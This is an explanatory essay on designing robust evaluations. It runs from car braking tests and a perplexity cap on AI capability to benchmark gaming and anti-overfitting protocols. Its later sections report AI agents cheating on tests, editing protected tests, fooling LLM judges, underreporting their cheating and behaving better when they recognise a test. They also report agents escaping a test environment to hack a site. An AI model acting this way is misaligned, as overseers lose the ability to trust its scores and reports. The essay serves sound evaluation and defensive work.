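| Honda CR-V, lit | 39% | 0% | 0% | 62% |
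| Mazda CX-5, unlit | 30% | 53% | 0% | 38% |
| Mazda CX-5, lit | 84% | 62% | 0% | 32% |
| Subaru Forester, unlit | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Subaru Forester, lit | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Across all the runs, the Honda hit the dummy 84% of the time and the Mazda 88%. Neither slowed at all when the dummy wore reflective strips on its arms and legs, placed like those on road workers' clothing. Human drivers recognise a person from the movement of such strips, but the researchers suspect that the moving strips confused the cars' sensors. The Subaru hit the dummy in only one run, after slowing by more than 80%, so the task was possible with 2023 technology. A test that used only dark clothes could not show this difference between the cars. The study covered only three models, so it can't show how common the problem is.

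More recent cars do better at night. For *Pedestrian Automatic Emergency Braking Evaluation* (2025), the American Automobile Association (AAA) repeated its 2019 night test on four cars from the 2024 and 2025 model years. The cars tested in 2019 avoided none of the collisions, while the newer ones avoided 60%. IIHS thinks its new emphasis on night performance has pushed manufacturers to improve, which is plausible, although sensors and software would probably have improved anyway. High-visibility clothing still had mixed effects at night, ranging from better avoidance to complete loss of detection, though by day the cars avoided 95% of collisions with a dummy wearing it.

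### Testing a range of conditions

Euro NCAP, which gives new cars in Europe their star ratings, concluded that manufacturers could tune a system to its test points. *Integrating Robustness in Euro NCAP 2026 Crash Avoidance Assessment*, by Palao, Schram and colleagues, describes experiments in which some cars did well in the standard scenario but reacted far less when testers added traffic cones or a parked car.

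Euro NCAP's 2026 rules therefore cover more conditions. In the scenario where the car ahead brakes, it used to run four cases, all with the same combination of speeds and point of impact. It now uses eleven speed combinations and seven points of impact. It also adds small variations, such as a pedestrian who walks slightly faster or at a different angle. The manufacturer first predicts how the car will perform. Euro NCAP then picks one variation at random for each scenario and checks the prediction on the track. A manufacturer can't prepare for just one variation, and it loses points if its prediction was too optimistic.

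Generally, about 80% of the points for a group of scenarios come from the standard range of conditions, 10% from more extreme speeds and positions, and 10% from the added variations. A car must earn at least half the standard-range points in a scenario before the variations count. This keeps a manufacturer from using robustness to make up for poor basic performance, but a manufacturer that ignores the variations can still get about 90% of the points.

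Euro NCAP still doesn't plan a track test for differences in pedestrians' clothing. It counts these as variations in appearance, for which it accepts the manufacturer's own field data. It can demand track tests for some other conditions, including darkness and headlamp glare. Euro NCAP might therefore still miss a problem like the Honda's unless the manufacturer had looked for it and reported it.

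American regulators set a legal minimum for automatic braking in May 2024. *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026) reports that the rule requires new cars to avoid hitting a vehicle ahead at up to 62 mph, detect pedestrians in daylight and darkness, and brake automatically for them at up to 45 mph. The regulator estimated that the rule would save at least 360 lives a year. The carmakers' trade association argued that it would make cars more expensive and frustrate drivers without really improving safety, and then went to court.

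In late November 2026 the regulator proposed moving the deadline from September 2029 to September 2031 because, as its head put it, the technology "has not progressed as much as expected". Perez (2026), in *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars*, also quotes a safety group that considers the delay unnecessary and dangerous. The Subaru's results show that one car could stop for pedestrians at 25 mph in the dark, but not that every manufacturer can do it at higher speeds without also braking for shadows and signs. A test with only real obstacles would miss that unnecessary braking.

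### Limiting AI capability by perplexity

AI companies are now debating a requirement that would work in the opposite direction, as a ceiling on how capable a model may be. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposed on 22 November that developers use perplexity as a shared measure. Jakub Pachocki is OpenAI's chief scientist. Perplexity describes how well a model predicts text after pretraining and before any later training. If the model gives the correct next token a probability pᵢ at each of n positions, then

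loss = −(1/n) · Σ ln pᵢ, and perplexity = e^loss

A lower loss means better prediction. OpenAI measures loss on internal code that it keeps out of training. According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, and models began to solve open mathematical problems at about 0.76. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as in the formula, the typical probability that models gave the right token rose from 37% to 47%. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70, which would be a probability of about 50%.

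A post that Davidmanheim (2026) quotes at length in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* proposes "common limits" based on perplexity and other measurements. Developers would promise not to cross a limit until they had reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. On 30 November, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman also argued for limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people.

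There is a good case for using loss as the measure. A benchmark covers only abilities that somebody thought to test, and nobody knows which ability will appear next. Loss measures the general process from which many abilities have emerged, and it has remained informative while models have outgrown many benchmarks. It also works no matter how much of the research is done by AI. A limit on computing power alone would miss models that improve through more efficient training. A numerical limit is also harder to argue about than a promise to have a convincing safety case. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes Ajeya Cotra of the evaluator METR, who calls perplexity "a natural metric to track and create limits around".

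Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied for the company on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's own loss curve and called loss an excellent research tool, but listed three drawbacks to using it for a limit: it doesn't reflect what a model gains from reinforcement learning, developers can change it through how they train and test, and such a limit would push them towards reinforcement learning, which "may be a more dangerous path".

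The evidence for the first drawback is strong. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) gives these figures from the reply, in which a higher index means a more capable finished model:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, although o3 scored 12 points higher. Three versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet also had nearly the same loss, even though their index scores rose from 130 to 140.

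Gaming a ceiling is unusual because the developer wants the model to look worse. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, imagine a model that never writes the letter Z. It could be extremely capable, yet any text containing a Z would give it infinite perplexity. A developer could also raise the loss more subtly, with little damage to the model. For example, the developer of a model with a loss of 0.68 could make it assign probabilities 22,000 times too low to 1% of the tokens, such as a rare formatting mark. Each of those tokens would add about 10 to the total loss, raising the average by 0.10, to 0.78. Auditors might notice this by reading the training code, or they could train the model a little more to see whether the loss drops again.

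Even honest scores aren't comparable yet, since each company uses its own code. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models also divide words into more tokens. If a word has a total loss of 1.4, a model that reads it as one token has a loss of 1.4 per token, while one that reads it as two has 0.7. Testing every model on the same text and dividing the total loss by the number of characters would fix this fairly easily. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could assemble such a text without much difficulty.

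Kaplan predicts that a limit would shift work towards reinforcement learning, as one would expect from any requirement that leaves it out. It is uncertain how much progress this shift would allow. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov found that among open-weight reasoning models with equal perplexity, scores on a capability index rose 52% as fast as at the open-weight frontier (95% interval 35% to 75%). If the same held for the leading companies, a limit would at most halve the speed of progress. But none of the developers in the study was working under a limit, and one that was would presumably put more effort into later training. Ivanov doubts that the result transfers.

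Larsen and colleagues think even a partial slowdown would be worthwhile. They see the omission of reinforcement learning as a reason to add more limits, not to reject this one. They worry more that companies would keep discovering better training methods during a limit, and could use them all at once when it was lifted or when one company broke it. Larsen and colleagues would therefore also restrict research on pretraining methods.

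The two companies disagree less than the argument suggests, because Pachocki admits that perplexity misses progress outside pretraining and wants to use other measurements alongside it. Kaplan proposes tracking overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring and how much AI speeds up AI research. On the evidence so far, Kaplan is right that a limit on loss alone would let through some of the models it is meant to stop. Adding a test of the finished model would catch those models, but neither measure would be much use if only the companies checked their scores. The Rupture Brief notes that OpenAI's two posts name no outside verifier, whereas Kaplan suggests independent testers and evaluators who work inside the companies.

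## Predicting how developers and models will raise the score

Larsen and colleagues asked what a developer would do to get around a perplexity limit, and found ways to game it before any company had adopted one. An evaluator can ask the same question about any test before publishing it. Flaws are easiest to fix then, because nobody has reported scores that a fix would make outdated.

### Listing the ways to gain points

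The evaluator estimates how much effort each way of gaining points takes a developer and how much it helps users. The table below gives rough estimates for SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 programming tasks. In each task, an agent gets a real bug report and the project's code, and it succeeds if its changes pass a set of tests.

| Way to gain points | Cost to the developer | Worth to users |
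|---|---|---|
| Make the model better at finding and fixing bugs | High | High |
| Train on more code from similar projects | Moderate | High for people who work on such projects, low for others |
| Make several attempts and submit the most promising | Low, though each task costs more to run | Some, if users would pay for as many attempts |
| Write changes that satisfy incomplete tests | Low, since reinforcement learning can find them unaided | None, because the bug remains |
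| Copy the real fix from the project's stored history | Almost none | None, because a new bug has no stored fix |
| Interfere with the program that reports the test results | Almost none | None, and possibly harmful |

Suppose four months of debugging would add 5 points to the score, and a week spent exploiting incomplete tests would add the same. A developer who cares only about the score gains about 17 times as much per week from the tests. The methods in the last three rows take little time and have no value beyond raising the score, so they are the ones likely to distort it.

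There is evidence for all three. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, cite findings that agents can pass 5.2% of the tasks without a correct fix, and that 24% of the top 50 leaderboard positions are wrong as a result. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, describe a model with a claimed score of 81.4% that had copied about a quarter of its right answers from the projects' histories. They also built an entrant that altered the reported results so that every task appeared solved.

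Predictions of how a developer will raise a score should account for the risk of getting caught cheating, but this risk may be small. Reiter argues in *Do LLMs cheat on benchmarks* that AI companies' valuations rise with good scores and don't fall when academics question those scores.

In *What does your benchmark actually measure?* (2026), the benchmark researcher shash42 proposed a question that helps find missing rows. If a model trained on enough examples like those in the test to score 90%, what would it have learned, and what would it still be unable to do? For SWE-bench Verified, it would probably have learned to fix well-described bugs in established projects, but it might still be unable to design a new program or work out what a customer wants from a vague request.

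This question is also useful to ask about PostTrainBench, which gives agents ten hours on one processor to improve small language models. Ten hours is barely enough for reinforcement learning, so the easiest approach is to download reasoning written by a stronger model and train on that. The two best agents when shash42 wrote, Claude Opus 4.8 and GLM 5.2, did this in most runs. Many people read the benchmark's scores as a sign of how close AI is to improving itself, but a company whose own model is already the strongest has no stronger model to copy.

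Making a test hard by keeping only the questions a model got wrong can also distort its score. Suppose the model has a 70% chance of answering each question in the original pool correctly. It would score 0% on the filtered test at launch but about 70% on a second try. Real errors are less random, so the jump would be smaller, but some of the apparent progress after launch would still come from how the questions were chosen.

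### Entrants that ought to fail

An evaluator can check for shortcuts by running programs that lack the ability being tested. The simplest is an agent that does nothing, which Zhu and colleagues tried on the airline tasks of τ-bench, the customer-service benchmark described earlier. It passed 38% of them, while an agent based on GPT-4o passed 35%. In some tasks, the customer asks for something the rules forbid, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket, so doing nothing leaves the booking in the correct state. The evaluator could fix this by also requiring the agent to explain the refusal.

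Wang and colleagues recommend running a do-nothing agent on every task and treating any score above zero as a flaw. The check takes almost no effort, but *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) found that a do-nothing agent still passes 5 of τ-bench's 115 retail tasks.

For question-answering tests, the evaluator can withhold part of the input that the model should need. If a model still picks the right option without seeing the question, the options themselves contain clues, for example because the wrong ones look artificial. Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, took this further by training a language model on the text of questions about images and videos, without the images or videos themselves. They split each test into five parts, trained the model on four and scored it on the fifth, repeating this until they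 had scored every question.

| Benchmark | Text-only model before training | After training on the other questions | Gain, before rounding |
|---|---|---|---|
| VSI-Bench | 24.7 | 42.7 | 17.9 |
| CV-Bench | 47.3 | 60.3 | 13.1 |
| MMStar | 24.2 | 29.5 | 5.4 |
| VideoMME | 29.2 | 33.4 | 4.1 |
| MMMU | 34.2 | 33.6 | −0.7 |

The large gains come from patterns in the answers. More than half of VSI-Bench's counting questions have the answer "2", and in CV-Bench's questions about which object is closer, books are the right answer 60 times out of 64. An ordinary test without images would have missed much of this, since the untrained model scored about the same on VSI-Bench and MMStar. MMMU, by contrast, has few patterns to learn, but GPT-4o correctly answered 52.3% of its multiple-choice questions without the images, apparently from general knowledge.

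Developers can benefit from these patterns without seeing the test. When Brown and colleagues trained a video model on 10,000 questions made from VSI-Bench's templates, its score rose by 20.4 points with the videos and 18.8 points without them, so most of the apparent progress in video understanding did not depend on the videos. The full audit of VSI-Bench's 5,130 questions took 36 minutes on one processor, so there is little reason to skip it.

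### Fooling an automated judge

Many tests of open-ended writing use a language model as the judge. In AlpacaEval 2.0, GPT-4 compares a model's answers to 805 requests with those of a reference model. Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, entered programs that gave the same fixed output whatever the request. Outputs that merely praised themselves won less than 1% of comparisons. But one designed to confuse the judge scored higher than the best verified models on three benchmarks:

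| Benchmark | Fixed output | Best verified model |
|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0, win rate adjusted for length | 86.5% | 57.5% |
| Arena-Hard-Auto, win rate | 83.0% | 82.6% |
| MT-Bench, score out of 10 | 9.55 | 8.96 |

The researchers developed the output without using the benchmarks' own requests, so keeping those requests secret would not have prevented the attack. AlpacaEval adjusts win rates for length because its judge favours long answers. The fixed output was short, so the adjustment raised its win rate from 76.9% to 86.5%. An evaluator who corrects for one bias should therefore run the failing entrants again afterwards. The evaluator can also pad some good answers with repetition and add flattery to some wrong ones, to check that neither change raises the score.

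Training can lead a model to exploit a judge's weaknesses without anyone intending it. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a reinforcement learning run in which a judge was used to reward right answers. The model started to write only generic opening lines, which the judge had been marking as correct. The researchers then tried ten empty or generic replies on other judges. On one set of questions, the most successful reply passed 79.7% of the time with Llama 3 70B, 28.9% with GPT-4o and 4.1% with Claude 4.

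Asking the judge to reason first or taking a majority vote didn't reliably help, but retraining the judge did. When Zhao and colleagues added 20,000 opening sentences, labelled as wrong answers, to a judge's training data, its error rate on the ten replies fell to nearly zero. However, *AdvJudge-Zero* (2025) searched for a wider range of misleading replies and found that a judge retrained this way still accepted 15% of them. The paper's own method reduced that to 10%. In reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, five of ten runs collapsed with the ordinary judge, and none did with the retrained one. Retraining can therefore make judges much harder to fool, but evaluators should still compare a sample of the judges' verdicts with human ones.

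### Attacking the whole test

Wang and colleagues automated the search for shortcuts with BenchJack. Its coding agent reads a benchmark's code and tries to build an entrant that scores well without solving any of the tasks. Its entrants got near-perfect scores on nine of ten popular agent benchmarks.

The researchers then had another agent repair the flaws. The original attacks almost always stopped working, but BenchJack found new ones, and exploitability fell by more than half on only four benchmarks. These four had better designs from the start, including strong separation between the agent and the grader. Three rounds of attack and repair brought exploitability below 10% on all four, and BenchJack could no longer exploit two of them, WebArena and OSWorld, at all, though another attacker might still succeed. Where the agent and grader shared an environment, patches were easy to bypass.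 An evaluator should therefore put the grader out of the agent's reach before writing any tasks.

### Watching capable agents take the test

An attack shows that a shortcut is possible, but not how often ordinary agents will take it. To find out, an evaluator can run several strong agents and read what they did. *HealthAgentBench* (2026), a set of healthcare tasks, did this before accepting each task. It redesigned the task if an agent found a shortcut, such as a grading script left within its reach, or if more than one answer was reasonable.

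Impossible tasks make cheating easier to count. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) took programming tasks and changed a test so that it contradicted the written instructions. For example, the instructions might imply that a function should return 4, while the test requires 5. They told the agents to follow the instructions, leave the tests alone and stop if the two conflicted, so any pass is a violation. For the tasks from SWE-bench, they also checked that neither the original fix nor an empty one would pass.

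GPT-5 passed 76% of these tasks when they came from SWE-bench, but only 2.9% when they came from LiveCodeBench, a set of shorter problems. A rate of cheating therefore describes a model in a particular test and can't be carried over to another. The conditions also mattered, as GPT-5's results on a version with two contradictory tests show:

| Change | Source of tasks | Cheating before | Cheating after |
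|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter instructions | LiveCodeBench | 92% | 1% |
| Stricter instructions | SWE-bench | 66% | 54% |
| A way to report a faulty task and stop | SWE-bench | 54% | 9% |

The option to stop helped Claude Opus 4.1 much less. Hiding the tests nearly eliminated cheating but lowered scores on the ordinary tasks. Making the tests read-only avoided most of that loss and stopped agents from editing them, though an agent could still write code that recognised the test and returned the expected value. *The Troy Moment* (2026) uses similar tasks to study what agents do after a task has become impossible, including attempts to change a protected test. These attempts may not show up in a pass rate alone.

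Another model can do some of the reading. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) found that a language model was very good at detecting clear cases of cheating on programming problems, and that extra hidden tests added little. Zhong and colleagues' monitors caught 86–89% of cheating on LiveCodeBench but only 42–65% on the more complex SWE-bench tasks, so people still need to read a sample. Asking the agent whether it cheated is not enough. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, reports that every model tested for cheating attempted it, and that the models didn't reliably report what they had done.

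Kouremetis (2026) found in *Every Model Cheats* that 37.1% of passes on a set of security tasks involved cheating. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026, shows much lower rates for the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models, such as 0.8% of runs for GPT-6.2 Astra. This difference doesn't measure progress, because the tracker uses different tasks and counts runs instead of passes. But the spread among models on the tracker is strong evidence that developers can reduce cheating. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 4.1% of runs and Grok 4.7 in 50.9%, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026). Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0%, compared with 62.8% for its Gemini 3.8 Flash.

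### What trials cannot predict

A model may behave better when it recognises a test. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task with a planted shortcut. The model took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt included a sentence identifying the task as part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. For Fable 5.1, the same sentence made little difference (57% and 53%). Fable 5.2 rarely took planted shortcuts in other tasks, yet it exploited a weak grader in an ordinary programming benchmark. peralice did this work in a couple of days and calls it tentative. If the findings hold up, low rates on planted shortcuts will be weaker evidence of how newer models behave elsewhere.

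Trials with single agents also miss what happens in teams. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, which covers experiments with 20,111 agents, Vaid (2026) told agents that work would be accepted if it passed the visible tests. Of the agents that saw no teammates' work, 33% cheated, compared with 94% of those that had seen a teammate's cheat accepted. Even when an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% of agents cheated. An evaluator who expects users to run teams should test teams, and developers should probably remove detected cheats from the shared record as well as rejecting them.

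Agents may also find a way to raise the score that nobody listed. In July 2026, according to InternetUA, a group of OpenAI agents broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts models and datasets, while looking for the answers to a cybersecurity evaluation. A short trial also cannot show what developers will do after months of competing on the test. Researchers try to predict this with equilibrium models.

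### Repairing, pricing or accepting a shortcut

Evaluators should usually remove shortcuts that raise a model's score without helping users. Leaving them in makes the evaluation inaccurate, and also unfair because it penalises models that follow the intent of the instructions (NIST, 2025).

But a repair can change what the test measures. Brown and colleagues removed the 54% of VSI-Bench questions with the most predictable answers. The trained video model's score fell from 44.7 to 32.0 without the videos, but only from 57.1 to 48.7 with them. Its advantage from seeing the videos therefore grew from 12.4 to 16.7 points, whereas removing questions at random left it unchanged. However, the repair removed 85.7% of the medium-difficulty questions about relative direction and only 2.3% of the easy ones, so the researchers released the reduced version as a separate test. An evaluator who removes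 questions should check the remaining mix against the deployment statement.

Pricing suits a shortcut that has some value to users, or one that the evaluator can detect but not prevent. The cost of extra attempts can appear beside the score, for instance. For cheating, suppose an agent that can't solve a task gains 1 point if its cheat goes unnoticed and loses L points if a monitor catches it. If the monitor catches a share d of cheats, the expected gain is

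(1 − d) − d · L

which is below zero when L > (1 − d) / d. A monitor that catches 89% of cheats needs a penalty of only about 0.12 points, but one that catches 42% needs about 1.4. Large penalties make false alarms expensive. If the second monitor also flags 5% of honest passes, each honest pass loses an average of 0.05 × 2.4 = 0.12 points, so a person should check the flagged cases before the evaluator deducts anything.

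An evaluator can accept a shortcut that users would be happy for the model to take. For example, a model that estimates a refrigerator's height from typical dimensions is using knowledge that would also help in a real kitchen, although a test that allows this should not claim to measure vision alone. Web search helps users by finding facts, but it can also let a model find the test's answers. Reiter cites a study in which some models' scores fell by 15% when researchers blocked access to Hugging Face, which hosted some of the test data. The evaluator can therefore allow search but block the sites that host the answers. Programmers can normally see their own tests, so an evaluator of coding assistants might leave the tests visible and count any attempt to edit them as a failure.

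## Protocols that make fitting the test less worthwhile

Developers can fit a model to a test even when its questions have no shortcuts or other flaws. They can work out the hidden answers bit by bit from the scores they receive, or train the model for exactly the kind of task the test contains. Evaluators can make both methods less worthwhile by changing how they run the test.

### How repeated scoring reveals a test

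Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning competitions, gives contestants the test inputs and keeps the right answers secret. Contestants upload their predictions and see a score. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes how someone could use these scores to climb the public leaderboard without building a model.

Suppose the test has 4,000 yes-or-no questions. The contestant uploads 1,000 lists of random answers, keeps the half that score above 50%, and combines them by majority vote on each question. A random list's score has a standard deviation of about 0.8 points, so the kept lists average about 50.6%. Each is slightly more likely to be right than wrong on any question, so a vote among 500 of them is right about 61% of the time. On new questions, the combined list would still score 50%.

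The inflation grows roughly with √(k/n), where k is the number of submissions and n is the number of test examples. Kaggle therefore limited how often contestants could submit and used a separate set of hidden answers for the final ranking. This protects the final ranking, but the public leaderboard can be misleading until then.

Careful researchers can fit the test by accident. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) simulated an analyst with 10,000 training examples and another 10,000 in a holdout set, which is data kept out of training. Each example had 10,000 attributes, all random noise. The analyst picked 500 attributes that correlated with the label in both sets and built a classifier from them. It scored over 63% on both sets, although no classifier could beat 50% on new data. The holdout set was no longer an independent check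 because the analyst had used it to choose the attributes.

### The reusable holdout

Dwork and colleagues' solution is an algorithm, Thresholdout, that controls the analyst's access to the holdout set. When the analyst checks a result, the algorithm computes it on both the training and holdout data. If the two figures differ by less than a threshold, such as 4 points, it returns the training figure, so the analyst learns only that the two roughly agree. If they differ by more, it returns the holdout figure with some random noise added and deducts one from a budget. When the budget runs out, it stops returning results. The threshold also varies randomly, so the analyst can't locate it exactly.

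An analyst can ask an enormous number of questions this way, provided that few of them reveal overfitting. In the simulation, Thresholdout prevented the false 63% result. When the researchers gave 20 of the attributes a real relation to the label, the analyst still found a good classifier. The reported figures are less precise, however, and can be wrong by about as much as the threshold. The researchers used a lower threshold and less noise than their proof requires, so the experiment shows that the method can work in practice without the full guarantee.

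### The Ladder

A competition doesn't need an accurate score for every submission, only for each team's best one. Blum and Hardt's Ladder algorithm uses this to reveal even less. The organiser chooses a step size η, such as 1 point, and then follows these rules:

1. Score the team's first submission on the hidden answers, round the score to the nearest multiple of η, and publish it as the team's best.
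2. Score each later submission on the same hidden answers.
3. If the new score beats the published best by more than η, round it and publish it as the new best.
4. Otherwise, publish the old best again and reveal nothing else.

If a team's best is 80%, a submission that scores 80.7% leaves it at 80%, and one that scores 81.4% raises it to 81%. With a step of 1 point, the published score can rise at most about 100 times, no matter how many submissions the team makes. The contestant with random lists can no longer tell which lists scored 50.3% and which scored 49.7%, so the majority vote has little information to use.

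Blum and Hardt prove that the Ladder's error grows at most roughly in proportion to (log(kn)/n)^(1/3), where k is the number of submissions and n the number of test answers, so it barely increases with more submissions. The guarantee is loose at realistic sizes. For 4,000 answers and 1,000 submissions, the bound allows an error of more than 20 points. But when they simulated an attack adapted to the Ladder, the error was no larger than expected from picking the luckiest random list, which is about 2.6 points for 1,000 lists, compared with 11 from the majority vote.

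The Ladder also has a version that sets its own step size, publishing a new best score only if it beats the old one by more than one standard error of the difference between them. In a test on 1,785 real submissions by 200 teams in a Kaggle competition on photo quality, this version barely changed the top ten, and the changes were not statistically significant. Contestants in that competition had hardly overfitted, so the test mainly shows that the Ladder does little harm when nobody is exploiting the scores.

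Contestants can weaken the Ladder by opening several accounts. According to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), the number of hidden answers needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts. The Ladder also withholds useful feedback. A team that makes three real improvements of 0.4 points each sees no change in its score until the third.

### Training for the test as a strategy

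The Ladder protects the answers to particular questions, but a developer can still collect 10,000 similar questions and train on those, which researchers call training on the test task. For a multiple-choice benchmark, this might mean training on other multiple-choice questions in the same format. This usually breaks no rule, and the score is accurate because the model has become better at that task. But a heavily prepared model may outrank a better model that was prepared less, and outsiders rarely know how much each developer prepared.

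Chen, Zhang and Hardt (2026), in *Leaderboard Incentives*, analyse this as a game. The benchmark's designer moves first and decides how to run it. The developers then decide, all at once, how much to train for it. Each model has an underlying quality θ, which the developers know and the designer doesn't. If a developer puts in effort e, the model scores v(θ, e), which determines its rank, and the developer's payoff is

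U = R_rank − c(e)

where R_rank is what that rank is worth and c(e) is the cost of the effort. The designer wants the ranking to follow θ. The researchers look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no developer can gain by changing only its own.

Ordinary benchmarks generally have no such stable outcome. Suppose two developers compete for a first place worth 10 units. Without special training, model S scores 80% and model W scores 79.5%. If neither developer trains, W's developer can gain 9 units by spending 1 on training to overtake S. S's developer can then retake the lead by training a little, W's developer can respond, and so on. Eventually the next step costs W's developer more than first place is worth, so it does best to spend nothing. S's developer then has no reason to train either, and the cycle starts again.

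Chen and colleagues prove that the only possible equilibrium is one in which nobody trains for the benchmark. That equilibrium fails if any developer can overtake the model ranked just above its own for less than the higher rank is worth. This is likely when models have nearly equal scores, as they do on very easy and very hard benchmarks. The proof assumes that each developer picks a specific amount of training, so it doesn't rule out an equilibrium in which developers choose at random. It predicts that developers will keep having a reason to spend money on the benchmark, but not that the ranking will always be wrong.

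### Tune-before-test

In the tune-before-test protocol, the evaluator gives every model the same extra training on the benchmark's kind of task before scoring it. If the amount is Δ, a model scores v(θ, Δ + e). The extra training reduces the advantage of models whose developers had already prepared them for the benchmark. It also gives developers less reason to prepare their models further, because each additional training step improves the score less than the one before.

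Chen and colleagues describe this with curves in which a model's score, on a suitably stretched scale, rises with the logarithm of 1 + e. Suppose models S and W have the same lowest and highest possible scores and learn equally fast, and W needs e₀ steps to catch S when the evaluator does no tuning. To catch up, W has to multiply 1 + e by a fixed factor, so after tuning it needs

e = e₀ · (1 + Δ)

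If e₀ is 18 and a higher rank is worth 1,000 steps to W's developer, 55 steps of tuning are enough to make overtaking S not worthwhile. If S learns three times as fast as W, which is plausible for a stronger model, three steps are enough. Chen and colleagues' example uses slightly different figures and needs about four steps.

With enough tuning, no developer can gain by training further if the others don't. When none of them do, each model gets the rank it would have earned on quality alone.

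The researchers tested the idea on five Qwen2.5 language models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, using size as a stand-in for quality. The benchmark was Winogrande, in which a model has to work out what a pronoun refers to. Without tuning, 18 more training steps for one model would have changed the ranking. After 3,000 tuning steps for every model, changing the ranking would take at least 384,668 more steps, or about 3.1 million examples. The estimate of 384,668 steps is rough, because the plotted results stop at 3,000 steps and it comes from extending fitted curves about 130 times further.

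### What tune-before-test assumes

The result depends on three assumptions: a better model scores higher after the same amount of training, additional training helps less and less, and the extra training a weaker model needs to match a stronger one doesn't shrink as the target score rises. The Qwen models fit all three, but they belong to one family with similar training. The assumptions are much less certain for models from different companies, where a model that starts behind may learn faster. If model A leads before tuning and model B leads afterwards, the protocol ranks B first, which is the right order only for customers who will train the model further.

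The assumption that each model has a single underlying quality, θ, is also strong. Chen and colleagues point out that θ can be a weighted sum of several abilities, with the benchmark setting the weights. Their proof still holds, but the ranking then reflects quality on that benchmark's mix of abilities. A model that is better at law and worse at mathematics has no single correct rank, even after tuning.

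The biggest practical obstacle may be access, because the evaluator needs each model's weights (its parameters) or a service through which it can train the model. Companies don't release the weights of most of the strongest models, so an independent evaluator can apply the protocol to open models but needs the companies' cooperation for the rest. If a company did the tuning itself, the evaluator would have to trust it to use only the agreed data.

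The evaluator also needs suitable training data, and the choice of data can change the result. In *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, Wang and Heckel (2026) tuned one small mathematics model on 1,000 examples from each of four datasets. Its accuracy on the mathematics benchmark MATH500 varied by over 16% depending on the dataset. They therefore designed a version that needs no training set. The model first learns the format through reinforcement learning on a single question with a known answer. Then it answers the benchmark's own questions many times, without seeing the correct answers, and receives a reward for agreeing with its most common answer.

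The choice of the single example changed MATH500 accuracy by less than 1%. The method also made the ranking of models more consistent between two mathematics benchmarks. When the researchers tuned on half of the MATH500 questions, models scored about equally well on the other half. In published results, fine-tuned versions of one model had beaten the original by an average of 27%. Most of this gap disappeared when all of these models received the same tuning, although a version trained on a stronger model's answers kept its lead.

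Wang and Heckel conclude that many reported gains in reasoning came from familiarity with the task. That is plausible, but their tuning is itself reinforcement learning on mathematics, much like the training that produced some of the fine-tuned models. The original model may have caught up partly because of this similar training. The second stage can also fail when a model's most common answer is usually wrong, since the reward then reinforces the error.

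### Private tests and random questions

Under tune-before-test, developers still get no credit for skills the benchmark leaves out. In *Strategic Evaluation* (a paper for NeurIPS 2026), Truong, Wang and colleagues ask whether an evaluator can encourage those skills without knowing what they are.

In their model, many tasks matter to society, and the evaluator knows only some of them. If the evaluator publishes a fixed list of test tasks, training that improves only other tasks doesn't raise a developer's score, however much it would help users. The researchers prove that, for any fixed list that omits some tasks, there are cases in which the AI model with the best score isn't the best one for society. This is a worst-case result, and a fixed test can still work well when skills carry over from one task to another, as arithmetic may to bookkeeping.

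Now suppose the evaluator draws a task at random and keeps it secret until it has scored the model. The developer has to guess what might come up, and does best by maximising

Σ π(f) · f(θ), summed over tasks f

where π(f) is the probability that it gives to task f and f(θ) is the model's score on that task. Take a developer with ten units of effort to divide between mathematics and writing, with the logarithmic returns described earlier. If the published test covers only mathematics, all ten units go there. If the developer thinks there is a 40% chance that the secret task will be writing, it puts 6.2 units into mathematics and 3.8 into writing. This works even if the evaluator has no writing tasks, so long as the developer believes that it might.

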